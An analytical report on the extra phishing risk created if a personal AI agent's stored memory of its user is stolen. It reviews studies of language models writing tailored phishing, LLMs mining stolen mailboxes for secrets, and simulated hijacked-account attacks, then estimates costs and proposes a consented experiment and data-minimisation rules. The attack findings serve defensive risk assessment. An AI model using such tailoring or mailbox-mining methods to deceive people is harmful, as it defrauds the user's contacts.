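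Czybik and colleagues blame the language models. A model given only a few facts tended to repeat them, which kept the email short and concrete. When it had more material, it paraphrased, and the email became more general. As evidence, they show that long profiles shared less of their wording with the source pages, and that less of each long profile reached the email.

This may be part of the answer, but the measurements are weak evidence for it. Emails typically used 17% of the words in long profiles and 18% of the words in the others. That share would tend to fall with longer profiles anyway, because an email has limited room. Medium profiles also followed their sources much less closely than short ones did, yet almost as many people clicked. The researchers didn't test the explanation directly by giving the model shortened profiles of the same people.

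The recipients could also differ. A professor with a long online record probably gets invitations to conferences and collaborations regularly, many from dubious organisers, and may delete them without reading far. That habit would protect against the tailored emails but not against a password request or a staff survey, which is the pattern in the table. If these people were more careful with all email, their click rate on the generic emails should have fallen as well. It didn't, although ten clicks per group are too few to rule out even a halving.

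A third possibility is that a longer profile gives the software more chances to make mistakes, and people recognise errors about themselves at once. Czybik and colleagues noticed that some profiles blended people with similar names. Maroni (2026) studied the effect of such errors in *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano. Of the 28 students who received a tailored email, 8 clicked, compared with 1 of the 27 who received a generic one. None of the five students addressed by the wrong name clicked. When the topic matched the student's interests, 7 of 14 clicked, compared with 1 of 14 when it didn't.

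The numbers are very small, and Maroni didn't assign students to the two groups at random. The result for names could easily be chance, though the result for topics is harder to attribute to chance. Two recipients wrote back to correct a mistake, one about their name and the other about a supposed interest.

A separate test in the thesis traced many of these errors to online profiles that belonged to the wrong person. The topic the software chose suited the profiles 85.5% of the time, but it suited the real person only 50.5% of the time. A thief with an agent's memory would rarely have this problem, because the memory belongs to a known user.

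Accurate details might also make people suspicious, if they wonder how a stranger knows so much. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, another master's thesis, found that at a professional services company, emails tailored to the organisation got more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests suspicion as a possible reason.

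Finally, a long profile doesn't necessarily contain more information. The models wrote the profiles, so some of the length may be padding or invention.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. Recipients' habits best explain the click rates for the generic emails, and mistakes probably add to the effect. More public information about someone didn't make the automated emails more effective, so it would be unwise to judge the danger of an agent's memory by its size alone.

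### Emails based on Instagram posts

University web pages mostly contain professional facts, while social media reveal hobbies, trips and friends. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected up to 20 posts from each of 200 public Instagram accounts and had five models write almost 18,000 phishing emails based on them. For ethical reasons, they sent none to the account holders. Instead, 70 people in the United States rated how suspicious a selection of the emails seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

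Half of the raters saw AI-written phishing emails, and the other half saw real phishing emails from a database of reported attacks. Both groups also saw harmless office emails. The average suspicion rating was 2.75 for the AI-written phishing emails and 4.44 for the real ones. Raters found the AI-written emails slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones shown alongside them, which averaged 3.11.

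These ratings don't measure how many account holders would have clicked. The raters couldn't know whether the personal details were true, and most of the details weren't. A typical profile contained eight or nine names, places and organisations, while the emails contained between 17 and 50, of which only one or two came from the person's posts. A stranger may be convinced by an invented club or event that its supposed member would recognise as false. The comparison also favours the models, because emails are added to such a database after somebody has recognised them as phishing.

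The study is more informative about how little material a tailored email needs. Each additional post revealed less new information, and the authors conclude that 10 to 15 posts are enough. The emails used only one or two real details. Finding one good fact therefore matters more to an attacker than having a complete record, and people often publish such facts themselves. If Dilys posts a photo from Lisbon, a stranger learns much of what is in entry 7 of her agent's memory, but only after she has left.

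### What automated tailoring costs

The cost of researching a target used to protect people from whom a criminal could gain little. When Heiding and colleagues did the research and writing by hand, each email took about 34 minutes. Their software did the same work for about four cents per email, or five including sending. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on web searches and about 50 hours on one graphics card to produce 4,010 emails, or three cents each. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost of writing an email at less than one cent, not counting the cost of collecting the posts.

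Building the software costs more. Heiding and colleagues estimate 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000. To find out when an attacker would recover that, they calculate the expected income from one email as:

income = m × p × q

Here m is the money from one successful attack, p is the click rate, and q is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. They set m at $136, based on industry estimates. They found no credible figure for q, so they used rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, with low, middle and high values of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%.

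With their own click rate and the middle value of q, an email brings in 136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72, on average. An attacker whose time is worth the global average wage would break even after about 9,900 emails. The break-even point falls to about 2,800 emails with the high value of q and rises to 46,000 with the low one.

These figures depend heavily on the 54% click rate. With the 10.4% rate from Braunschweig and everything else unchanged, the income falls to about 33 cents per email, and the attacker needs about 66,000 emails to break even. A criminal group could still reach that number by using the same software against many organisations. It could also pay much less to build the software now that AI can do most of the programming.

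All of this assumes that the emails get past spam filters. The university in Braunschweig told its filter to let the test emails through, but the researchers found that it would otherwise have flagged only 1 of 3,949. A language model may do better. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious various emails were, it flagged all 51 AI-written emails from their experiment. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of them.

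Claude also raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of genuine mail would still flag none of 18 about one time in twenty. The researchers estimate that screening 1,000 emails with newer models would cost between $3 and $9, so cost is not a great obstacle to this defence either.

An attacker who wants to send Dilys a tailored email would save only a few cents on research by stealing her agent's memory. The theft would be worthwhile only if private information made her much more likely to respond, or made a successful attack more profitable.

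## What private knowledge of relationships and routines adds

The best-known evidence that knowing someone's relationships helps an attacker is *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005). It describes an experiment at Indiana University in which students received an email that appeared to come from a friend. Later work usually dates the paper to 2007, when a journal published it.

The researchers copied friend lists from public social networking sites and matched them against the university's address book. The email led to a website outside the university that asked for the student's university password. A control group got the same email from an invented person with a university address. An attempt counted as a success only if the student entered a valid password, which is a much stricter test than clicking the link.

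Of the 487 students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) in the control group.

The participants were 18 to 24 years old, and the researchers picked people who had disclosed a lot about themselves online. Few knew how easy it was to forge a sender's address, and many were convinced afterwards that the researchers had broken into their email. Mail services now check for forged addresses, so an attacker would more often have to hijack the friend's account or write from an unfamiliar one. There is no good reason to expect 72% today, though a known sender probably still has a large advantage over an unknown one.

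The researchers meant to send a third group of students a message that a friend had forwarded from several other friends. Because of a coding mistake, each student instead got a message that was addressed to somebody else and appeared to come from the student's own account. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their passwords. The message made no sense, so familiar names may have been enough to persuade many of them.

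The friend lists were public, so the experiment measured the value of knowing about a relationship, however the attacker got that knowledge. A stranger might learn from social media that Owen is Dilys Harker's brother, but probably not that she messages Bea most evenings.

### A request from the boss

A sender's rank can persuade people even when the sender doesn't exist. Jagatic and colleagues mention an exercise at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link that a fictitious colonel had sent them about their grades.

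Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested how real working relationships affect phishing at a large American university. Lateral phishing comes from inside the recipient's own organisation, usually from a hijacked account. Working with the researchers, the university's security team sent each of 9,129 employees, including student workers, one of three kinds of message. A communications professional wrote half of the templates and GPT-4 wrote the other half. This table combines the results for both.

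| Apparent sender and subject | Sent | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 3,031 | 652 (21.5%) | 329 (10.9%) |
| A university address, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 3,070 | 259 (8.4%) | 102 (3.3%) |
| An unknown colleague, about a job offer | 3,028 | 141 (4.7%) | 32 (1.1%) |

The supervisor's message got more than four times as many clicks as the unknown colleague's, and about ten times as many people entered data. Click rates were almost the same whether the professional or GPT-4 had written the message (21.7% and 21.3%).

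The relationship can't explain the whole difference, because the messages also had different subjects. Professional development is a normal thing for a supervisor to ask about, while fake job offers were the most common kind of phishing at this university. A message from an unknown colleague might have done better with a more routine request.

None of this required private information, since the university's public directory shows who reports to whom and everyone in a group got much the same text. Yet the supervisor's message got about twice the click rate of the automated emails that Czybik and colleagues tailored to each person in Braunschweig. The comparison is rough because the two universities and their staff differed, but it suggests that a believable sender can matter more than detailed facts about the recipient. An attacker needs control of an internal account, or a convincing forgery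 of one, to send such a message.

Knowledge of how an organisation works may also help an attacker. In *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, more than half of the staff clicked in a first campaign of emails customised with inside knowledge, although most could recognise generic ones. The click rate fell to 21% when a spam filter helped them. Customised emails differ from generic ones in many ways, so this exercise can't show which piece of inside knowledge mattered.

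### Four levels of workplace detail

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) added personal details to phishing emails one step at a time. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who each supplied their name, workplace, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that person. GPT-4o then wrote two emails for each participant at each of four levels of detail. Four emails failed to arrive, leaving 1,436 to judge.

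The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They saw the emails in random order, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100, and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

| Level | What GPT-4o knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Level 1, plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
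| 3 | Level 2, plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only Level 4, the top level, clearly raised the stated intention to click. The odds of choosing the link were 2.29 times as high as at Level 1 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.43). At Levels 2 and 3 they were about 1.4 times as high as at Level 1, but the confidence intervals included no difference. The estimated odds at Level 4 were about 1.65 times as high as at Level 3 (2.29 / 1.39).

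This is also roughly where public information runs out. Anyone can look up many people's employer and job title, but the name of the colleague they are working with this month is more likely to be in their mail and calendar. Because each level kept everything from the one before, the design can't separate the effect of mentioning the coworker from that of mentioning the project, or either from the effect of including more details.

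Francia and colleagues also sorted the emails by sender after the experiment. 300 emails, all at Level 4, came from an invented person who mentioned the real coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of them. The other 58 emails at Level 4 came from a department or from a named person who didn't mention the coworker. The published percentages imply that participants would have opened the link in about 12 of these (21%), a lower rate than at Level 1.

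So the gain may have come from one well-placed name. The evidence is weak, because there were only 58 emails and GPT-4o chose the sender each time, but it fits the results from Indiana.

GPT-4o never posed as the coworker, so the experiment tested the effect of mentioning someone the recipient knows. Impersonating that person could have a larger or smaller effect. The chat experiments with friends and relatives did test impersonation, but the impersonator did not ask for anything.

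### Why wrong details exposed the message

Participants also explained what made their highest- and lowest-rated emails convincing or suspicious. Personal relevance came up 329 times, as a reason for belief in 67% of cases and for doubt in 33%. People believed emails that matched work they did, such as drawing up schedules, and doubted emails that contained mistakes. One email mentioned lesson plans to a participant who doesn't write any, and another mentioned a team that doesn't exist at the participant's workplace.

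A correct detail suggests that the sender belongs to the recipient's circle. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on phishing with language models, says it is unclear whether invented context can work as well as real information. Invention seems risky when it concerns something the recipient knows well, because a wrong detail suggests that the sender is an outsider.

The channel a message came through was an even more reliable sign that it was fake. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative. Some participants expected a colleague to share a document in Microsoft Teams, or to phone about something serious. GPT-4o had a list of facts about each person but no record of how people at that workplace contacted each other.

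A personal agent connected to mail, messages and calendar would have such a record. Dilys's agent can see that suppliers email her, that Owen texts her, and that he would find an email signed "Regards, Dilys" odd. None of the four levels included this kind of knowledge, so the experiment may understate what a thief could do with a real agent's memory.

### What people say they would do

People who say they would open a link might not actually open it. At Level 1, participants said they would click in nearly a third of their judgements, though those emails used nothing more personal than the name of a workplace. In Braunschweig, about 4% of staff actually clicked on generic emails.

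The survey could have distorted the answers in either direction. Participants had just answered questions about phishing and knew that every email was fake, which probably made them more careful. But they had nothing to lose by choosing the link. The survey included no genuine emails for comparison and no warning banners, and participants couldn't ignore a message the way people ignore much of their mail.

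These problems affected all four levels, so the differences between levels are more reliable than the percentages. Even so, a rise of 11 percentage points in a survey might be much smaller or larger in a busy inbox.

Among the responses that rejected the link, reporting the email fell from 37% at Level 1 to 28% at Level 4, while just deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. This shift is worrying even if nobody clicks, because an employer can't warn other staff about an email that nobody reports.

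### Writers who knew more about their targets

GPT-4o had to use whatever details it received, whereas a human attacker can decide which are worth using. SpearSim, a simulation that Xu (2023) describes in *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning*, let people make that choice. It involved 28 groups of four university students. In each group, one student wrote spear-phishing emails and the other three managed inboxes as fictional Enron employees. Those three thought the study was about how people handle email.

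In half the groups, the writer knew only the target's name, gender, location, date of birth and education. In the other half, the writer also knew about the target's spouse, children, banks, job and coworkers. Each writer edited templates and sent nine emails, earning points for those that worked.

Recipients were suspicious of 44% of the emails from writers with little information and 19% of those from writers with more. Xu, Singh and Rajivan (2023), in *Personalized persuasion*, summarise the result as people being 2.97 times more vulnerable. That figure is a ratio of odds, where

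odds = share who respond / share who don't

Assuming recipients acted on every email they didn't suspect, the success rate rose from 56% to 81%, making it about 1.4 times as high. The odds of success rose by a larger factor, because odds grow much faster than percentages when most people respond.

The emails that used more kinds of information didn't do measurably better, and using the target's name made no clear difference. Xu suggests that the extra knowledge helped writers find a better story and a better person to impersonate. The better-informed writers also worked harder, making about 167 more edits per email.

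The first part of that finding is less certain than it sounds. Only 126 emails came from well-informed writers, and some combinations of information occurred just six or eight times. All three combinations that added something to the basic facts had estimated odds of success between 2.6 and 3.7 times as high as the basic facts alone. None of these differences was statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss an effect of that size.

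The result for impersonation is much clearer. The odds of a response were about 13 times as high when the writer posed as a friend, and 26 times as high when the writer posed as a coworker, as when the email claimed to come from a company. However, writers chose these roles themselves and used them most often with a template about job applications, which worked better than the one about bank accounts anyway, so the template may explain some of the advantage.

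SpearSim also left out most of what makes a relationship hard to fake. The recipients were playing invented people, so they had no memories of the supposed coworker and didn't know how that person usually wrote. The experiment shows that private facts help an attacker choose whom to impersonate, but a real brother like Owen would be much harder to fool, because he remembers the person being impersonated and knows how they write.

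### Continuing a stolen conversation

Someone who hijacks a mailbox can reply to an existing conversation instead of inventing a relationship. Darktrace's *Thread Hijacking* describes how attackers follow the exchanges in a stolen account and then join one, for example to redirect a payment. The real messages above the reply provide the pretext. If two companies have spent a week discussing an invoice, the recipient expects another email about it.

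This is one form of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier, or takes over their account, usually to obtain a payment. According to *Key findings from the 2026 Sublime Email Threat Research Report* (Baskin, 2026), such attacks and related fraud made up nearly 32% of email threats in 2025, and thread hijacking was increasing. Abnormal AI (2026) examined nearly 800,000 email attacks from the second half of 2025 and classed 61% of the business email compromise attacks as supplier-related.

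Both companies sell email security, and their figures count the attempted attacks they detected. The figures don't measure how often a reply in a real thread succeeds where a new message would have failed. They may also leave out the most skilful replies, which are the hardest to detect.

Bethany and colleagues describe a real attack on the university they studied. Attackers took over seven accounts, targeted senior people with urgent messages and set up inbox rules to hide their activity. They wanted passwords, mainly to divert payments to an overseas account. The university spent more than 2,000 hours of staff time on the incident, at an estimated cost of $73,500.

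Criminals have often made poor use of the mail they steal. Bethany and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 113 million emails sent by employees at 92 organisations, in which most lateral phishing was generic. The attackers had whole mailboxes to draw on, but reading years of correspondence presumably took too long.

Language models remove much of that obstacle. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes using models to search half a million emails from about 150 Enron employees. Without human help, a model found highly sensitive facts, including an executive's affair with another employee. Searching the whole collection for passwords and similar secrets cost between $60 and $100 with the cheapest suitable models, or roughly 40 to 70 cents per employee. The researchers expect attackers to use the same ability to identify contacts over whom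 the victim has authority and to write to them in the victim's style.

There is some evidence on how much correspondence an attacker needs, but only from a simulation. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play Enron employees. Some played attackers with hijacked accounts, and the others were told to watch for phishing.

The researchers measured detection with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen phishing email looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. When attackers wrote to the person they contacted most, the score was 0.874 with no past emails, 0.776 with one, and 0.731 with five, then stayed about the same up to twenty. If people behaved similarly, a handful of recent messages would give an attacker most of the benefit of having past emails.

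Detection also varied with the relationship, from a high of 0.621 between close teammates to a low of 0.463 when the attacker posed as the boss of the recipient's boss. In the latter case, the simulated recipients were slightly more suspicious of genuine mail than of phishing. Miao and colleagues suggest that close teammates may use other channels, so an email between them looks less natural. That would fit the comments about Teams and phone calls in Francia and colleagues' survey. But no person read any of the emails in the simulation, and a language model may trust a senior manager for different reasons than an employee does.

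A thief with only the stored entries about Dilys would know that she approves supplier payments on Friday afternoons, but wouldn't have the supplier's last email, the invoice number or a thread to reply to. Someone who controlled the agent could find all three in her mail. Thread fraud therefore depends much more on live access or verbatim records than on a list of facts about the user.

### Timing and routine

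The same payment request might plausibly succeed on a Friday afternoon and fail on a Tuesday. Much of an agent's memory concerns its user's routines, but nobody seems to have tested the effect of timing separately. In all of these experiments, timing changed along with the sender, the subject or the amount of detail.

Most of the indirect evidence concerns what people expect. In the interview study *Falling for Phishing* (2021), 94% of participants' decisions could depend on how likely they thought they were to receive the email. One participant was expecting a message about a password they had just changed on a website. According to the study, phishing can also succeed by coincidence, for instance when it arrives around the time of a regular utility bill.

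The same thing happened in Bethany and colleagues' study. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and some of them had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day, which the senders didn't know. The eclipse email was deliberately timed, but private knowledge gives no advantage when the event is public. The wording still mattered, since 10.3% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's version of that email and 6.7% on the professional's.

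Coincidences like these could hide a large effect. Suppose 5% of people are expecting a particular bill, and 20% of them click on a fake one, compared with 4% of everyone else. A criminal who sends it to everybody gets a click rate of

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.8%

An attacker who knows which people are expecting the bill gets a 20% click rate, about four times as high, with the same message. The numbers are invented, but they show why a low click rate for generic phishing doesn't mean timing is unimportant. A proper test would send the same message to randomly chosen people either just before or well after an event they were expecting, and compare the click rates.

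Travel is even less well studied. Dilys's week in Lisbon could give an attacker an excuse for writing to Owen from an unfamiliar number and make her harder to reach if he tried to check. She might need to be unreachable for only a few hours. In the Indiana experiment, 70% of the successful logins came within the first twelve hours. An hour in the swimming pool may be enough if Owen tends to deal with his messages over breakfast.

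Knowledge about timing also goes out of date faster than knowledge about relationships. *SoK* warns that messages based on old profiles may not fit the recipient's current situation, and in Francia and colleagues' survey that kind of mismatch made people suspicious. The Lisbon dates are of little use to a thief after 19 March, and the biopsy makes a poor pretext once Dilys has her results, but an attacker can still use the fact that Owen is her brother.

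## How much risk the agent's memory adds

A thief who steals an agent's memory could have deceived some of the same people without it, so added risk counts only the difference. For one user over one year, a simple formula is:

added risk = E × N × (W − B) × L × A

E is the chance that someone who would misuse the memory gets hold of it during the year, and N is the number of people that thief then targets. W is the share of those people who do what the thief's message asks when the thief has the memory, and B, the baseline, is the share who would do it if the thief didn't. L is the share of successes that cause a loss, and A is the average size of those losses.

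B depends on the attacker, because it covers everything that person could find out some other way.

The formula assumes that the memory changes only the success rate, which is probably too simple. Dilys Harker's brother Owen sends her his half of the care-home fees each month. A thief who knew this could ask Owen for a payment he expects to make, which might raise L as well. The formula also counts only money, so it leaves out the harm to Dilys if a stranger learns about her biopsy.

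### Fifty contacts

Suppose Dilys has 50 contacts and the thief writes to all of them. In the Braunschweig experiment, about 4% of university staff clicked on generic phishing, 10% on emails a model had tailored with public information, and 24% on emails a person had tailored. If the memory raised the click rate from 4% to 10%, three more of Dilys's contacts would click. A rise from 10% to 24% would add seven clicks.

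These rates come from a very different setting, in which trained and forewarned staff received work mail from strangers. Neither rise measures the value of private knowledge. Among staff with public profiles, 5.9% clicked on the generic emails, so the fairer comparison gives about two extra clicks instead of three. The rise of seven is even more misleading, because the human writer in Czybik and colleagues' test had no more information than the models.

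The survey by Francia and colleagues comes closer to testing private details. When the emails included a coworker and a shared project, the share in which people said they would open the link rose by almost seven percentage points. If people did as they said, about three more contacts in 50 would open the link.

### From clicks to money

Most people who click probably lose nothing. Heiding and colleagues used a middle value of 2.35% for the share of clicks that lead to a payment. At that rate, three extra clicks per theft would lead to about 0.07 extra losses, or one more victim for every 14 thefts.

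Real attacks also suggest that the share is small. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examined phishing from 154 hijacked work accounts. The researchers estimated that just over 11% of the attackers got into at least one more employee's account, although the attackers typically wrote to dozens or hundreds of people. If each attacker had written to 50 people, each recipient's chance of losing an account would have been about 0.23%, far below the 4% click rate for generic phishing. The researchers couldn't see every success, so the true figure may be higher.

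The size of a loss varies widely with the type of fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the number of complaints and the total losses for each type, and the last column is calculated from these two figures.

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,127 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | about $40,000 |
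| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |

None of these rows fits an attack on Owen well. The FBI assigns each complaint to only one type, so a phishing email that leads to a diverted company payment may appear only in the last row. Confidence fraud includes fake emergencies involving relatives, but also romance scams that can last months.

Figures on imposter scams fit a little better. The FTC (2026), the US consumer regulator, received more than a million reports of these scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. About four in five people who reported one had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). These figures imply an average loss of about $17,500 among those who lost money, which is 25 times the median because a few people lost huge sums. An expected loss has to use the average, even though a typical victim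 loses far less. The fit is still loose, since the FTC found that more than half of the money went to people posing as businesses or government agencies.

Many victims never report a loss. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that true losses are over seven times what the FBI recorded. Most of that gap could come from uncounted victims, so the estimate doesn't show that the average loss is seven times higher. If people are more likely to report large losses, the $17,500 average is too high.

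The remaining term is the chance of exposure, and nobody has published it for agent memory. An old figure for email accounts can stand in for it. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Benko, Margolis and colleagues, 2014) covers hijackings carried out by hand rather than with automated tools. Google put these at nine attempts a day per million users, according to Softpedia's *After collecting info on the victim a phishing attack ensues* (2014). If every attempt succeeded and hit a different person, 0.33% of users would be hijacked each year.

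With these values and the rise from 4% to 10%, the result for Dilys is:

0.0033 × 50 × 0.06 × 0.0235 × $17,500 ≈ $4 a year

If the theft happens, the expected extra loss is about $1,230, which comes to about $4 a year after allowing for the chance of theft. A rise from 10% to 24% would increase these figures to about $2,900 and $9.50. Across ten million users, $4 each would come to $40 million a year. Dilys gets the benefit of the agent, but her contacts would bear this loss. The calculation covers only the first round of victims. In the same Google study, according to Slate (2014), a hijacked user's contacts were 36 times as likely as randomly chosen users to lose their own accounts to hijackers.

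### Three attackers

The next table shows how much the added risk depends on what the attacker already has. It assumes a 24% click rate when the attacker has the agent's memory, because nobody has measured the real rate.

| What the attacker already has | Click rate without the memory | Extra clicks among 50 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the contacts' email addresses | 4% | 10 |
| Addresses and public information | 10% | 7 |
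| Dilys's whole mailbox | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps none |

An attacker with only the addresses could get three of those ten extra clicks by searching the web, at about three cents per person, so the memory adds only the other seven. The memory matters more to an attacker who doesn't know who Dilys's contacts are. If it names all 50 and shows how to reach them, all 12 expected clicks are extra, because without it the attacker would have nobody to write to in her name.

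The figure of seven extra clicks is based on a 10% click rate for an attacker who uses public information. If a current model already reaches 24% with the same information, the agent's memory adds risk only if it raises the rate above 24%.

An attacker who has the user's whole mailbox may gain almost nothing from the agent's memory, because a model can summarise the original messages. Carlini and colleagues divided the Enron emails by employee, gave each collection to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe everyone that employee was writing to. An agent does much the same work when it builds a memory of its user's relationships. The experiment cost several thousand dollars for 150 people in 2025, or tens of dollars each. They also found that GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

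Many attackers might not bother with a summary. In Ho and colleagues' data, only 7% of attacks used targeted messages. Most of the others mentioned a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account, which requires knowing nothing about the recipient.

But those attacks took place in 2018, when a person would have had to read the mail. The hijackers in the Google study searched mailboxes for terms such as "wire transfer" and "bank", according to Slate, presumably because this was the fastest way to find money. With an agent's memory, an attacker can skip much of that search, because it already records that Dilys approves supplier payments on Fridays and shares the care-home fees with Owen.

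Whether that saving matters depends on what an attack earns. Carlini and colleagues model the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing it. Heiding and colleagues assumed $136 from each successful attack. At that rate, seven extra clicks are worth 7 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $22, so paying tens of dollars to have a model read the mailbox might have used up the gain. A stolen memory would have cost nothing to read. This advantage shrinks as models get cheaper, and it is unimportant for a target worth thousands of dollars.

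The memory may also contain things that aren't in the mailbox. Dilys texts Owen and Bea but emails her suppliers, so her mail shows little of how she writes to the people closest to her. An agent connected to her mail, texts and calendar can combine all three. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office assistant that tags each new memory and links it to closely related ones, which lets it connect a meeting invitation with a later change of deadline. Dilys's agent has linked her dates in Lisbon to the fact that Owen has her spare key. It has also inferred when she doesn't look at her phone, and it stores the clinic's alarm code, which she may not have given anyone else in writing.

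This is the stronger part of the reply, but it holds only if the thief has just the mail. Someone who controls Dilys's laptop can probably read her texts too, and a stolen Google login may open her calendar. For such thieves, the memory probably adds little beyond what she told the agent directly. It adds more for someone who gets the memory without the mailbox, such as the developer of a malicious tool.

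### Which unknown matters most

This table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at the values that gave $4 a year. The range for exposure is a guess, from a tenth of the Google figure to ten times that figure. The other ranges come from the studies and statistics above.

| Term | Low value | High value | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure | 0.033% | 3.3% | $0.40 to $40 |
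| Difference in success | 0 points | 20 points | $0 to $14 |
| Share of clicks that cause a loss | 0.6% | 7.9% | $1 to $14 |
| Average loss | $1,127 | $123,000 | $0.26 to $28 |

The difference in success is the unknown that matters most for deciding whether a memory is dangerous to keep, even though exposure and average loss have the widest ranges in dollars. Those two are unlikely to be zero, and neither can show whether the memory helps the attacker. The difference in success could well be zero for an attacker who already has access to the user's mailbox, and then the memory adds no risk, however common or expensive the attacks are. It could even be negative if the agent has inferred something wrong and the attacker repeats it to a person who knows better.

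Providers could estimate exposure from their own incident records. The difference in success needs an experiment.

### An experiment to measure the difference

No published test seems to have had the same attacker write to the same kind of people with and without a real agent's memory. Francia and colleagues decided against a field test because it would have meant sending highly personal deceptive messages to real workplaces. Consent from both the agents' users and their contacts would remove much of that difficulty. Researchers could recruit people who have used a personal agent for at least six months, along with contacts who agree to receive test messages at some point over the following months.

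They would assign each contact at random to a message based on one of four sets of material:

- public information
- public information and the agent's memory
- the user's mailbox
- the mailbox and the agent's memory

The same model would write every message, all with the same apparent sender, request and time of day. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the agent's memory helps an attacker who can search the web, and comparing the last two would show how much it helps one who has access to the user's mailbox.

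The researchers should run the two mailbox conditions twice, once with a small budget for reading the mail and once with a large one. If the memory helps only when the budget is small, it is useful because it saves reading. If it still helps when the model has read everything, it must contain something useful that the mailbox doesn't.

The test would need to measure more than clicks. It could ask contacts to approve a small payment that the researchers never collect, and record who approves it, who reports the message and who checks with the user by phone. Some genuine messages should go out during the same period, to show whether contacts have become suspicious of everything.

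Each user would have to read the drafts first and remove anything too private to send. This is necessary, but it would remove details like the biopsy, which may be the most persuasive. The consent process would also make contacts more wary. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people who had not been warned clicked more often. Both problems would probably make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

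Detecting a smaller effect takes more participants. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), about 110 contacts per group would be enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 24% one. Distinguishing 24% from 27% would take about 3,300 per group. If each user brought 20 willing contacts, filling both groups for that comparison alone would take around 330 users.

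## What personal agents should decline to retain

Until someone runs that experiment, providers and users have to decide what an agent may keep even though they don't know how much a thief would gain from it. Data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs, offers a default. Under it, anyone who wants to store something has to say what it is for, even if nobody has shown that a thief would misuse it.

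### What European law requires

In the European Union, data minimisation is a legal duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes an organisation has for it. The organisation may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. Article 25 extends both limits to default settings, including how much data an organisation collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it. A provider therefore does not meet this duty if it stores everything by default and lets users opt out.

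How much an agent needs to retain depends largely on how narrowly the provider defines its purpose. An agent claiming a refund on a television needs the receipt for a few weeks, but one meant to "help Dilys Harker with her life" might one day need almost anything she has written. A January 2026 report on agents by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists overly broad purposes among the new risks, along with the use of more data than a task needs and the concentration of personal information in personal assistants.

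The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals engaged in purely personal or household activity. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, list private correspondence and address lists as examples, so Dilys can probably let her agent read Owen's texts without any duties under this law. The agent's provider still has to comply, because the recitals exclude companies that supply the means for private use from the exemption. The exemption doesn't cover Dilys's job either, so the law may treat her agent's notes about the clinic's payments differently from its note about her mother's care home, even though both are in the same memory.

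Four data protection authorities published documents on agents between November 2025 and March 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The Spanish regulator's guide, AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), tells organisations to store only the minimum an agent needs to operate. It applies this limit to information about third parties and to anything that would let someone infer a profile. It recommends fixed retention periods for each category of data, separate memories for separate purposes, and regular deletion of unused entries and unnecessary credentials. It also says users should in some cases be able to switch off persistent memory, which it distinguishes from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored.

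The guide also applies minimisation to the individual steps of a task. An agent checking an email's spelling does not need the recipient's name. When it sends the email, it needs the name but does not need to analyse the text.

The AEPD wrote this guide for organisations and left out domestic use. In October it advised ordinary users, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) ("AEPD urges people not to give AI agents permanent authorisations"). It also told them to review their agent's memory and history, which is sensible but leaves the work to the user. The ICO doubts that end users can always carry that responsibility and suggests it may fall on suppliers, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. That seems right for agent memory, because users can't review what a provider's summary page leaves out.

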